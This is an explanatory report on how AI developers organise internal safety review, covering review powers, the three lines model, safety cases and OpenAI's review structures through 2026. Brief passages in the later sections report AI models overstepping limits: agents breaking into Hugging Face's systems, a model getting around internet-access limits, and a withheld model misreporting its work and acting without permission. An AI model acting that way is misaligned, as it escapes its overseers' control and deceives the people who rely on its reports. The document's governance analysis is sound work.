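# How AI developers can organise internal safety review across product teams

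## What is an internal safety review body, and what powers can it have?

An internal safety review body is the person, team or committee inside an AI developer that runs safety review across the developer's product teams. In a safety review, people who did not build a model or product examine whether it is safe enough for its next step, such as a wider test or a public release. A product team builds and releases a model, feature or service and is responsible for its schedule and results. The review body can be as small as one employee or as large as a department with its own budget. Its powers can range from only reading about a release to stopping it.

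Developers need such a body because their product teams share a model. Training a large general-purpose model costs too much for a developer to train a separate one for each product. One team puts the model in a chat application, another gives it a code editor and a terminal, and another sells access to outside programmers, who build things the developer may never see. Each team usually knows only its own version of the model well. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the European Union's code for developers of general-purpose AI, defines "model" so that one model may have many versions, which differ in their tuning, tools or safeguards. For the assessment of large-scale ("systemic") risks, the word generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones, with and without safeguards, and those in wide use.

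Suppose the team that trained the model found it good at locating flaws in software, but judged this tolerable because the chat application filters such requests. The coding team assumed the model had already been tested and put it behind a different interface without that filter. The company now has a coding agent that can find flaws and act on them, and neither team's analysis covers it.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) lists several causes of such gaps: nobody may be responsible for the risk, two teams may each assume that the other is handling it, or the responsible person may lack the expertise, information or time to deal with it. Any of these can lead a company to wrongly judge a system's total risk acceptable. How often this happens at AI developers is unknown. Schuett points to moderate and severe cases in a public database of AI incidents, but concedes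 that no public data show how many began with a gap between teams.

Companies in other industries have the same problem. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, warns that risks to a whole enterprise become harder to detect when each function does not share its information. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer. In the survey, 60% of organisations had not started integrating this work or were just starting, and only 9% of respondents reported a mature effort.

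### What the reviewers examine

In safety-critical industries, reviewers often assess a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies them to the most capable AI systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into an argument, the evidence for it, an objective and a scope.

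The objective and the scope matter especially where several teams share a model. The objective has to be an outcome, so "we ran the best available tests" does not count as a safety case. The scope fixes the conditions under which the argument holds, so an argument that the model is safe inside the chat application does not carry over to the coding agent, and somebody has to notice when a team reuses it there. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* adds that a safety case covers a system from the start of development to its retirement, and can include analyses of single components and of the whole system. Product teams can write the component analyses, but none of them is an obvious choice to write the analysis of the whole system.

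### The ladder of powers

The review body's formal powers, which can be roughly ranked by strength, determine what it can do about a weak safety case. In the examples below, a product team is about to let its assistant read and send users' email.

1. To be informed: the team sends the body its test results and its launch date.
2. To advise: the body tells the team that the assistant should ask the user before it sends anything.
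3. To convene: the body calls the email, coding and model teams to one meeting, because all of them rely on the same filter.
4. To demand a written answer: the team has a week to explain on paper why it means to launch without the confirmation step.
5. To set requirements: the body rules that every product able to send messages must ask for confirmation first.
6. To hold a gate: the team may not launch until the body has finished examining how the assistant handles malicious instructions hidden in incoming mail.
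7. To veto: the body finds the protection too weak and stops the launch, and only the chief executive can overrule it.
8. To direct the work: the body takes two engineers off the interface and sets them to rebuilding the filter.

A review body is only coordinating product teams when it gives them advice, holds meetings with them or demands written answers, because a team can go along with all of this and still launch the product it planned on the day it planned. Demanding an answer comes closest to directing, since the team has to do something, but it only has to explain itself. The body starts directing teams when it sets requirements that change the product.

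People often run gates and vetoes together. A gate is a point in development that a project may not pass until a stated review is complete. Once the reviewers have finished, the gate opens, even if they found a problem and the team's own manager chose to live with it. A veto is the power to stop a release, subject only to being overruled by a named superior. So a company can have a gate at every stage of development and still have nobody below the chief executive who can refuse a launch. (In practice a slow gatekeeper has something like a veto. A team that waits a month for its review has lost the month, whatever the review concludes.)

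Escalation means taking an unresolved disagreement to someone with authority over both sides. A body can have this right alongside almost any of the other powers, so it isn't ranked among them. A body that can only advise, but can take its advice to the chief executive the same day, may have more influence than one that can demand written answers but has no one to take them to. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) uses the word more broadly, to include cases where nobody disagrees. It asks for a clear escalation process whenever the level of risk changes, so that senior managers can decide quickly.

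### Size, power, reporting line and visibility

Arguments about whether a developer should have a "strong" safety function tend to mix up four separate choices.

A review body's size is its headcount and budget. Its formal power is the highest rung it can reach on the ladder. A small body can have more formal power than a large one. For example, a single officer who must approve every launch has a veto, while a team of sixty evaluators may test every model and send its findings to the product teams but be unable to block a launch.

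The reporting line determines who hires the head of the body, who sets its budget and who hears about problems. The head may answer to the executive in charge of products, the chief executive or the board of directors. The IIA notes that companies may want, and regulators may require, a direct line to the board for people such as a chief risk officer, and that some regulated financial institutions are required by statute to arrange one. A direct line lets the head raise concerns with people whose bonuses do not depend on the launch, but it gives the head no power over product teams.

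Visibility is how widely people inside and outside the company know that the body exists and what it has found. Every engineer may know whom to call about a worrying test result even though the public has never heard of the body, or a company may advertise a safety committee that its own engineers could not name. The European code addresses internal visibility. One of its indicators is that anonymous surveys find staff aware of the channels for raising concerns about systemic risks.

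Internal review bodies range from a coordinating role to a central safety office. A coordinating role is a small body, usually with a low profile, that convenes, compares and advises but cannot order or stop a product team. A central safety office is a large body with its own staff and budget and the power to set requirements and block a release. Most possible arrangements lie somewhere between, and size and power can vary independently, since a single officer may have the power to sign off on releases while a team of sixty evaluators does not. Anyone who proposes to "strengthen" a review body should therefore say which of the four choices they want to change, because adding staff, for example, does not oblige anyone to respond to the body's reports.

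### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies use the three lines model to sort the work of managing risk into roles. People in the first line build and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line gives them expert help, and monitors and challenges how they manage those risks. The third line is internal audit, which is separate from the first two lines and checks for the board whether the safety process works as described.

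The three lines model probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s, and it spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The IIA published its own version in 2013 as the "three lines of defense". The IIA (2020) dropped "defense" from the title, and IIA's *Statements of Position* includes a further revision dated 8 July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that this revision says more about coordination and overlapping duties but keeps the core structure. European rule-makers have arrived at a similar division of labour. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the duties a developer must clearly assign include risk oversight, risk ownership and monitoring.

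Schuett's article applies the model to AI companies. He puts the managers of individual AI products in the first line, or the lead researchers at a smaller laboratory, and gives final responsibility there to an executive such as the chief technology officer. The second line consists of the risk management team and the legal and compliance team. He thinks large companies should expand an existing risk team's role to cover AI, because a new team just for AI could spread responsibility too thin. He also advises against giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. On this view, a developer can employ many safety researchers and still lack a review body.

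Schuett looked for good studies of whether the model reduces risk and found none. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. One survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany compared audited business units with unaudited ones and found that managers in the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk. The sample was small, and the survey measured impressions. In a 2015 worldwide survey of internal auditors, 75% of respondents said that their organisation followed the model, but habit could explain its popularity as well as merit could. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), an article from a seller of risk software, recounts that the model did not prevent the financial crisis, although Britain's financial regulator had noted as early as 2003 that many firms used it. Schuett counts such failures as weak evidence against the model, since the firms may have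 applied it badly.

Critics have given reasons why the model might fail even when a company follows it carefully. Staff in the second line may lack the skill to challenge the first, or may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. When there are several layers of checkers, each can also end up relying on the next to catch problems. The model is best used as a vocabulary for describing who does what. This seems to have been the original intention too. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, Marks recalls IIA leaders telling him in 2013 that they meant the model to explain where auditors stand in a company, not to serve as a framework for companies to adopt.

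### Where the review body fits, and why the fit is loose

A review body belongs in the second line, between the first-line teams that build the product and the third-line auditors who check the safety process for the board. Mims describes second-line specialists as supporting the first line while keeping enough distance to spot patterns, which closely matches the work of comparing hazards across product teams. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that the senior managers who decide on a risk be different people from those who advise on it, to avoid a conflict of interest, and that a chief risk officer be accountable for the process without making the risk decisions.

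A coordinating role passes that test easily, but a central safety office has more difficulty. Schuett places a legal team in the second line only if it has no decision power; a team responsible for ensuring compliance belongs to the first. By the same reasoning, a review body with a veto belongs to the first line, because it helps decide which risks the company takes. If the body could stop a launch and doesn't, people will treat its silence as approval, which weakens the possible defence that a veto can only refuse risks, not accept them.

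The IIA's answer is that the lines are roles and need not match boxes on an organisation chart, so one team may hold first- and second-line duties at once. It adds that the second line is "never fully independent from management", whatever its reporting line. This is sensible, but it leaves a practical danger that the first line will rely on the second to catch its mistakes. *The Three Lines Model*, a post on the banking consultancy blog banking.vision, describes a case in which second-line staff had taken over day-to-day control work. The departments they supervised came to rely on their approvals and eventually no longer saw themselves as fully responsible for the quality of their own data. The remedy was to give the first checks back to the departments and leave the compliance staff to set standards and make spot checks. This is one unverified anecdote from a firm that sells advice, but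 the same thing could also happen at an AI developer, because a product team that expects the safety office to catch every hazard has less reason to look for hazards itself.

Some work is hard to assign to a single line. Marks gives the example of information security staff, who design and run controls and also advise others on theirs. He doubts that the IIA's 2026 wording still makes clear who is in the second line. A similar case at an AI developer is the team that builds the misuse filter and is then asked, as the company's experts on filters, whether it is good enough.

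The review body's role can also overlap with that of internal audit. Auditors examine the review process, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists release gates, escalation and the controls on overriding a decision among the things they could check at an AI developer. A company short of staff may want its auditors to run the gates too. The Society for Corporate Governance's *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026) warns that such overlaps can leave people reviewing their own work. The IIA permits them with safeguards, but under its 2020 paper auditors decline to give assurance on any activity for which they are, or recently were, responsible. If auditors run the gates, someone else therefore has to tell the board whether the gates work.

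## How do AI developers arrange safety review now?

At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a committee of senior staff reviews the most capable models and recommends what to do with them. The chief executive or their delegate decides, and a committee of the board of directors oversees the decision. These rules come from the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive. That September it proposed that several senior leaders should each be able to veto a training run, and in November it described a safety review between the stages of a model's development.

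Other developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, have their own rules, so OpenAI's arrangements don't show who can stop a release elsewhere. The companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI says that the two reports its reviewers use resemble those in Anthropic's safety policy, and that Meta's framework helped shape OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

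### Which releases the reviewers see

OpenAI's review committee, the Safety Advisory Group, has a narrow formal job because the company's Preparedness Framework covers only "severe harm". OpenAI defines this as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and the acceleration of AI research by AI.

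Each capability has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for example by giving someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" when it opens a new route to severe harm, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for a High model before releasing it. A Critical model also requires them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

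Much of ordinary product safety lies outside these limits. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a tracked danger and left it to its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning with its tools, and its misuse investigations. Similarly, if an assistant kept sending users' private email to the wrong people, the Safety Advisory Group would have no reason under the framework to review it.

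The framework addresses the problem of several teams sharing one model. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to AI agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's own staff use them. It also applies when a team changes the conditions of use so much that the earlier safety reports no longer fit. In the earlier example, the coding team put a shared model behind a new interface without the chat application's filter. That change should trigger a new review if the model had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the rules apply. But OpenAI does not name the person who must tell the group that a product has changed, so the rule depends on the coding team, or someone watching it, realising that the old analysis no longer holds.

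### From test results to a launch

A covered release goes through five steps.

1. OpenAI runs automated tests with scores fixed in advance that suggest a threshold may be near. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best settings and tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.
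2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold or that it has not, or it can call for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways in which the planned release could lead to severe harm, matches each to the safeguards against it, gives evidence that they work and estimates the risk that remains.
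4. The Safety Advisory Group recommends the release, asks for more evidence about the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and suggests stronger ones or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive or a designated person decides whether to launch and accepts whatever risk is left.

The Safeguards Report is close to a safety case. For a coding agent that could help criminals break into computers, for example, OpenAI might claim that the model refuses to help with break-ins even when users try to trick it. The evidence could be how much effort expert attackers needed to get past the refusals. OpenAI might also claim that its monitoring would catch a criminal who got past them, based on the detection rate in staged attacks. Each claim concerns one planned release, so the argument has the limited scope that a safety case needs.

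OpenAI also expects to reuse many safeguards and to need few new ones for most releases. Reuse saves the product teams a lot of work and is probably unavoidable for a company that releases models so often. It also makes it more important that someone checks whether a safeguard tested in one product still works in another.

### How much power the group has

At OpenAI, a product team cannot launch a covered model on its own authority while the Safety Advisory Group is still reviewing it. However, the company's rules allow leadership to decide without the group's participation, and they specify that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that it cannot block a launch by never finishing its review. The review is therefore optional for the chief executive, the only person who can approve the launch.

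The group does make some decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and decides whether doubtful cases need review. These powers may matter more than they appear to, because the threat model determines what the testers look for, and the group approves it before any particular launch date is at stake. An executive who wants to override a recommendation just before a launch will then find it harder to argue that the company was testing for the wrong thing.

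Other rules weaken the group. Leadership appoints its chair and members, and members serve one-year terms that leadership may renew. OpenAI says this is meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. But to stay on, a member who has spent the year recommending delays needs reappointment from the people whose launches were delayed. The group must also try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable advice, but it gives product teams an easy way to object to recommendations they dislike.

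The group's standard can also change. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. A reviewer who argues for a stronger filter may therefore be told that a competitor's launch has made it pointless, and will then have to answer claims about the whole industry as well as OpenAI's product.

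OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gained some of its importance as the role of the company's Preparedness team, created to track catastrophic risks, shrank. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a news report from April 2025, OpenAI had brought "all governance" of these risks under the group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. The head of the Preparedness team had moved to another job, and a spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work. One committee therefore judged safety analysis produced by several teams. This can work if the committee has enough time and expertise to notice when the teams' reports are inconsistent, but a committee of leaders who mostly have other jobs may lack that time or expertise.

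### Who can overrule the chief executive

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board may review release decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) had already stated that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The committee's chair at that time was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

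Oversight by the Safety and Security Committee is the strongest formal check in OpenAI's structure, but its value depends on what the committee is told. Company leadership briefs the committee on safety tests for major releases, so the people who want to launch also describe the risks of launching. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would also meet regularly with representatives of the safety and security teams, which gives it a second source of information. But the published rules don't entitle the Safety Advisory Group to take a rejected recommendation to the committee. The committee may ask for the recommendation, but it first has to know that it exists.

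Anyone at OpenAI can also report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework through the company's policy on raising concerns, and OpenAI has committed to tracking and investigating these reports. This helps when someone skips a required test, but it is less help to a reviewer whose advice was rejected, because the rules allow the chief executive to reject the group's advice.

### What the 2026 legal framework adds

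In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. The new document does not change who makes release decisions. For those details, it refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that lets leadership act without the Safety Advisory Group. When OpenAI announced the new document, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

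The main change is in which harms count. OpenAI's legal definition of a serious risk includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The document also covers loss of human control over a model and harmful manipulation of people, though it gives reviewers little to assess on manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and doesn't define levels of danger for it, as it does for the other risks. It also argues that monitoring for manipulation after release will often do more good than testing before it.

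OpenAI assigns oversight of serious risks to the board of its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, to meet the European code's requirement for clearly assigned duties. The subsidiary is the legal provider of OpenAI's models in the EU. A separate American company, OpenAI OpCo, is responsible for complying with the California law. OpenAI does not explain what the Irish directors could do if they thought a model too dangerous for Europe and the chief executive in California disagreed. Its section on responsibilities also does not name an executive responsible for the risk of a particular model. The section describes, in general terms, managing risks throughout a model's life and using legal and compliance reviews to check that staff follow the framework.

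Those compliance reviews are the closest either framework comes to an internal audit of the release process. OpenAI provides for audits of its security controls, such as protection of the files that contain a model. Neither framework assigns anyone outside management to tell the board whether the Safety Advisory Group receives complete reports, or how often leadership acts without the group.

Under the 2026 framework, the reviewers in the Safety Advisory Group can propose amendments to the rules, as can the head of safety systems, the head of Preparedness, the general counsel and several other executives. OpenAI's lawyers run the amendment process and present important changes to the board's safety committee and the Irish directors. The list of people who can propose amendments shows that OpenAI still had the post of head of Preparedness in May 2026, a year after it divided that team's work,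 but not how many people the head directs.

### The July 2026 merger of safety and research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), drawing on a report in Wired, described a staff memo about the change by Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Glaese had been a vice president of research and head of alignment, the work of making models pursue what their developers and users intend. She became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, described the change as part of a long series of departures and disbanded safety teams at the company.

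In giving his reasons, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models, products and launches. This argument has some merit. A safety team that works alongside the researchers can ask for a different training method months before a launch, whereas one that first sees the model a week before can only approve it or object.

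The merger also makes one executive responsible for both research progress and safety. When the two conflict, Glaese weighs them first, and the head of safety systems has to either persuade her before anyone more senior hears the case or go around her. How serious this is depends on how she and her successors behave, which the memo could not determine.

OpenAI's merger did not formally change the Safety Advisory Group, which is a committee and not one of the teams that moved. But under the Preparedness Framework the group supervises the whole process "in partnership with the safety organization leader", who is now part of the research organisation. The group also depends on reports about models that research teams build, and safety teams in the same organisation now help to test those models. The merger may have made these reports better informed but less independent.

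### Vetoes over training

The Safety Advisory Group's work centres on releases, but a model can do harm before anyone releases it. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them got around limits on its internet access.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than that of an aircraft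 or a nuclear plant.

According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, OpenAI's guidelines proposed that several senior leaders should review the safety case for each training run and that each should have a new power to veto the run. The leaders named were the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The executives in charge of the run would be responsible for the safety case and for the response to any accident, and OpenAI would count both in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

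Under the Preparedness Framework, nobody below the chief executive can refuse a release. The September guidelines would let the head of safety refuse a training run, which is a much stronger power than giving advice. Tying performance reviews to the safety case may matter just as much in practice, since it gives executives who want the run a personal reason to find its problems early.

However, three vetoes give less protection than the number suggests. If each leader independently had an even chance of spotting a serious flaw in a safety case, the chance that all three would miss it would be one in eight. But if they all read the same document, written by the same research team, and the flaw lies in something the team left out, that chance could be close to a single reader's, which is one in two. The head of research is also responsible for the work under review, and the head of safety systems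 has reported to a research vice president since July. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the proposal but wanted the board and members of the technical staff to hold vetoes too, so that one level of management would not hold all the power.

The proposal is also limited to reinforcement learning and does not cover the use of models inside the company or their release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A head of safety with a veto over training could still only advise on whether to release the finished model to customers.

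It is hard to tell how much of this OpenAI now does. IT之家 reported that the company had begun to put the recommendations into practice and expected to revise them. OpenAI restarted its frontier training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, according to Singh's Reuters report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Singh attributes the restart to additional safeguards, including a ban on internet access during training, and does not mention a safety case. By November the company said it had introduced safety cases, and it had agreed to show some of the documents to outside assessors, so some safety cases exist. It is not known whether any leader has used a veto or would feel able to.

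### Reviews between stages

OpenAI gave its fullest account of review during development in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. It divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, sealed computing environments meant to isolate it from the outside world. Next, OpenAI's employees use it for practical work. Finally, the company makes it available to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before it enters the next stage.

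These reviews are gates in the strict sense. They also close a gap in the Preparedness Framework, which requires review of an agent used only by employees only if it substantially extends what AI can do. Reviewers can ask for different evidence at different stages. Early on, when nobody knows how the model will behave, OpenAI relies mainly on the sandbox and on monitoring. Once employees connect the model to their own files and tools, the sandbox protects them much less, so reviewers need evidence about how the model behaves.

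OpenAI's account is vaguer about who does the reviewing. It says that determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee. This wording is weaker than the Preparedness Framework, which makes the group responsible for reviewing every release within its scope. "May" leaves open whether the group sees a given decision at all, and "with" suggests consultation more than independent review.

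The group probably still reviews every release that it had to review before, along with some of the other decisions in the November account. That account covers many more decisions than the older framework does, including moves from research to internal use that pose little danger, and a committee of busy leaders could not sensibly study each one. OpenAI was also tightening its other rules at the time. But the company may instead have begun to treat the group's involvement as optional for its own staff as well as for its chief executive. It could settle the question by stating which decisions must go to the group.

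### What OpenAI does not disclose

Outsiders can learn little about safety review even when it stops a release. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI dropped a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. Saachi Jain told the Wall Street Journal, whose report thezvi quotes, that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

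Someone at OpenAI gave up a release because of the test results, which is good evidence that safety findings can reach the people who decide, though it reveals little about the formal review process. The published reasons concern honesty and overstepping, neither of which the Preparedness Framework tracks as a danger. It is unclear from Jain's account whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended against the launch, a stage review blocked it, or executives thought customers would dislike the model. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision on television as part of the normal course of business.

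For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results for each danger it tracks and its reasons for releasing the model, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. It does not commit to publishing the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, and compare it with the decision, but the public cannot. Neither framework requires OpenAI to publish the group's membership, its staff and budget, how often leadership has rejected its advice, or whether the board has ever reversed a release.

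These facts would show whether the group has influence. If leadership had accepted all of its recommendations, including several that delayed the company by months, the lack of a veto would hardly matter. If leadership had accepted only the recommendations to proceed, the group's reviews would be little more than a formality. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and alleges that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An allegation is not a record of decisions, though, and the outside assessors OpenAI admitted that month may not provide one either. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of their four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices.

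The table shows where OpenAI's reviewers and overseers sit on the ladder of powers, based on OpenAI's published documents and press reports up to the end of November 2026.

| Who | Strongest stated power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Advises on releases and can ask for more evidence; approves threat models | Leadership can decide without it |
| Reviewers between stages | Hold a gate before internal use and before release | OpenAI does not make clear which decisions the Safety Advisory Group must see |
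| Head of research or a vice president, head of safety, and chief scientist | Each can veto a training run, under the September 2026 guidelines | Covers reinforcement learning only; extent of adoption unknown |
| Board's Safety and Security Committee | Demands reports; can delay a release along with the full board | Relies largely on briefings from leadership |
| Full board of directors | Reverses a decision or orders a different course | No published record of its use on a release |
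| Board of OpenAI Ireland | Oversees serious risks for EU purposes | No stated power to block a release |

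## How can a review body coordinate product teams without directing them?

A review body that cannot give orders can still influence a release by choosing the questions every product team must answer, comparing the answers, and requiring someone to sign for any hazard the company decides to accept. To do this, it needs only the first four rungs of the ladder of powers, up to demanding a written answer, plus the right to escalate.

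The chief executive, or another superior of all the product teams, has to require them to announce and analyse their releases and reply to findings. Product teams are busy, and few would fill in forms for a colleague with no power over them. With that requirement in place, the review body can coordinate the teams without issuing orders of its own.

The working method below has seven steps. It combines practices from corporate privacy offices, laboratory safety and safety engineering, so the evidence for it covers individual steps rather than the method as a whole.

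Suppose three teams at an AI developer plan releases for the same month. The memory team is giving the company's assistant long-term memory, so that it can use facts from a user's old conversations in new ones. The posting team is letting the assistant publish on outside websites, such as forums and review sites. The model team is updating the shared model to a version that is better at bringing in background information the user has not mentioned. After the launch, a woman asks the assistant to post a hotel review. The assistant remembers that she was in town for cancer treatment and posts a review under her name saying that the hotel was convenient for the oncology clinic.

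### Step 1: Teams announce planned releases

Each team tells the review body what it plans to release, when, and what will change. The body can then ask for changes while they are still easy to make. It also gets a list of everything the company is about to release, which no product team has. That list may be the only place where the memory, posting and model projects appear together.

The step fails when a team thinks its change is too small to mention. Here, the model team is the most likely to think so, because it may see an update as maintenance. OpenAI's rule on changed products has the same weakness.

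Attaching the announcement to something the team already needs probably helps more than sending reminders. Bamberger and Mulligan (2013), in *Privacy in Europe*, a study of how large companies manage personal data, quote a German data protection officer who did this. The officer joined the firm's existing process for funding software projects and told projects "you get your money only if you get our approval". That amounts to a veto, but a review body that only coordinates could use the same method to require less. A team would get its launch date once it had filed an announcement, whatever the review body thought of the release.

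### Step 2: The review body sorts releases by risk

No review body has enough staff to study every release closely, so it asks each team a few short questions and uses the answers to decide which releases need closer study. Some American firms in Bamberger and Mulligan's research leave this to junior privacy staff in their business units, who act as "issue spotters or triage personnel" and pass hard cases to specialists.

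Sorting releases by rating gives the review body some influence over design, because a high rating slows a team down. A team whose product posts on users' behalf might decide that its first version will only write drafts, which users then post by hand. Sorting also gives teams a reason to learn which answers lead to a low rating. The body can examine a few low-rated releases at random to check whether teams are tailoring their answers.

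A worse failure comes from rating each release by itself. Long-term memory stores private facts but shows them only to the person they concern, so it might rate as medium. Posting is public, but the user asks for each post, so that might be medium too. The model update passed its usual tests and rates as low. As a result, none of the three gets a close look. The body should therefore also rate how many other products a release touches. The model update rates highest on that scale because every product uses the model.

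### Step 3: Each team writes its own analysis

Teams whose releases warrant closer review analyse the hazards themselves, using a template shared by all teams. Each team names one of its members as a liaison, who is the contact for safety review and is accountable for the content of the analysis.

If the reviewers write the analysis, the builders can ignore it as a document they had no part in. Reviewers also know the product less well, though they have less reason to go easy on it. A safety tutorial from MIT lists a "culture of paperwork" among the kinds of safety culture that go with high accident rates. In such a culture, a group that has little contact with the designers produces most of the safety paperwork, which therefore has little effect on the design.

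The review body writes the template, so it decides what the teams have to think about. The most useful questions for finding hazards between teams are what information the feature takes in, where its output can go, which version of the model the team tested, and what the team assumes about other teams' products. The three teams might answer as follows.

| Team | Why it judged its release safe | What it took for granted |
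|---|---|---|
| Memory | Only the user who supplied a fact can see it again | The assistant's replies go to that user and to nobody else |
| Posting | The assistant publishes only what the user wants to publish | Everything the assistant draws on comes from the user's present request |
| Model | The new version gives more relevant answers and passed its privacy tests | Tests in a private chat cover the ways in which products use the model |

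Each team is right about its own product, and each analysis would pass if a reviewer read it alone.

This step fails when the analysis becomes a formality. A team can copy its last analysis and change the date, or choose a liaison without considering who is suited to the role. Even a conscientious liaison may lack the time to do the work or the standing to give a manager an unfavourable result.

### What privacy offices show about liaisons

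Companies have had similar liaisons for years to protect personal data. Bamberger and Mulligan's project included more than sixty interviews in North America and Europe between 2008 and 2012, mainly with the heads of privacy at large companies. All the American heads thought they needed trained employees inside each business unit to catch problems while a product was still in design. One had twenty people who worked only on privacy, and directed 300 more through their business units. Another had thirty to forty full-time staff and 400 part-time. The German heads had between four and seventeen direct reports, and wider networks of four to 300 people.

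One German officer said he wrote fifteen guidelines and policies in a day, alone in an office at headquarters. He was a lawyer and knew how to draft them, but they had "absolutely no effect" because he had nobody to put them into practice.

For their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan extended the research to more than 100 interviews in five countries. In an interview with Solove, a law professor, they said the best firms combined staff embedded in business units with a high-status head who had access to the board. The leading American and German firms came closest to this. In France, Spain and Britain, privacy work was more isolated from the rest of the business.

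Accounts from product staff are less encouraging. For *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) interviewed American engineers, programmers and lawyers about how they design products. Few of the engineers remembered ever discussing their work one-to-one with a lawyer or privacy specialist, though some had attended short assemblies on security. Many thought privacy meant encryption.

Both accounts could be accurate. Bamberger and Mulligan chose people whom experts had named as leaders in the field, and say their results do not describe firms in general. Waldman's findings are preliminary and do not come from a representative sample either. A head of privacy could also have 300 people on a list while most engineers have never spoken to one of them. A review body that wants to know whether its liaisons are effective should therefore ask the engineers.

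### Step 4: The review body compares the analyses

In this step, the reviewer finds the hazard in the hotel review by checking whether any team's release makes another team's assumptions false. The memory team assumed that the assistant's replies go only to the user, but the posting team is about to publish some of them on the internet. The reviewer can identify this conflict from the teams' analyses, without running any tests.

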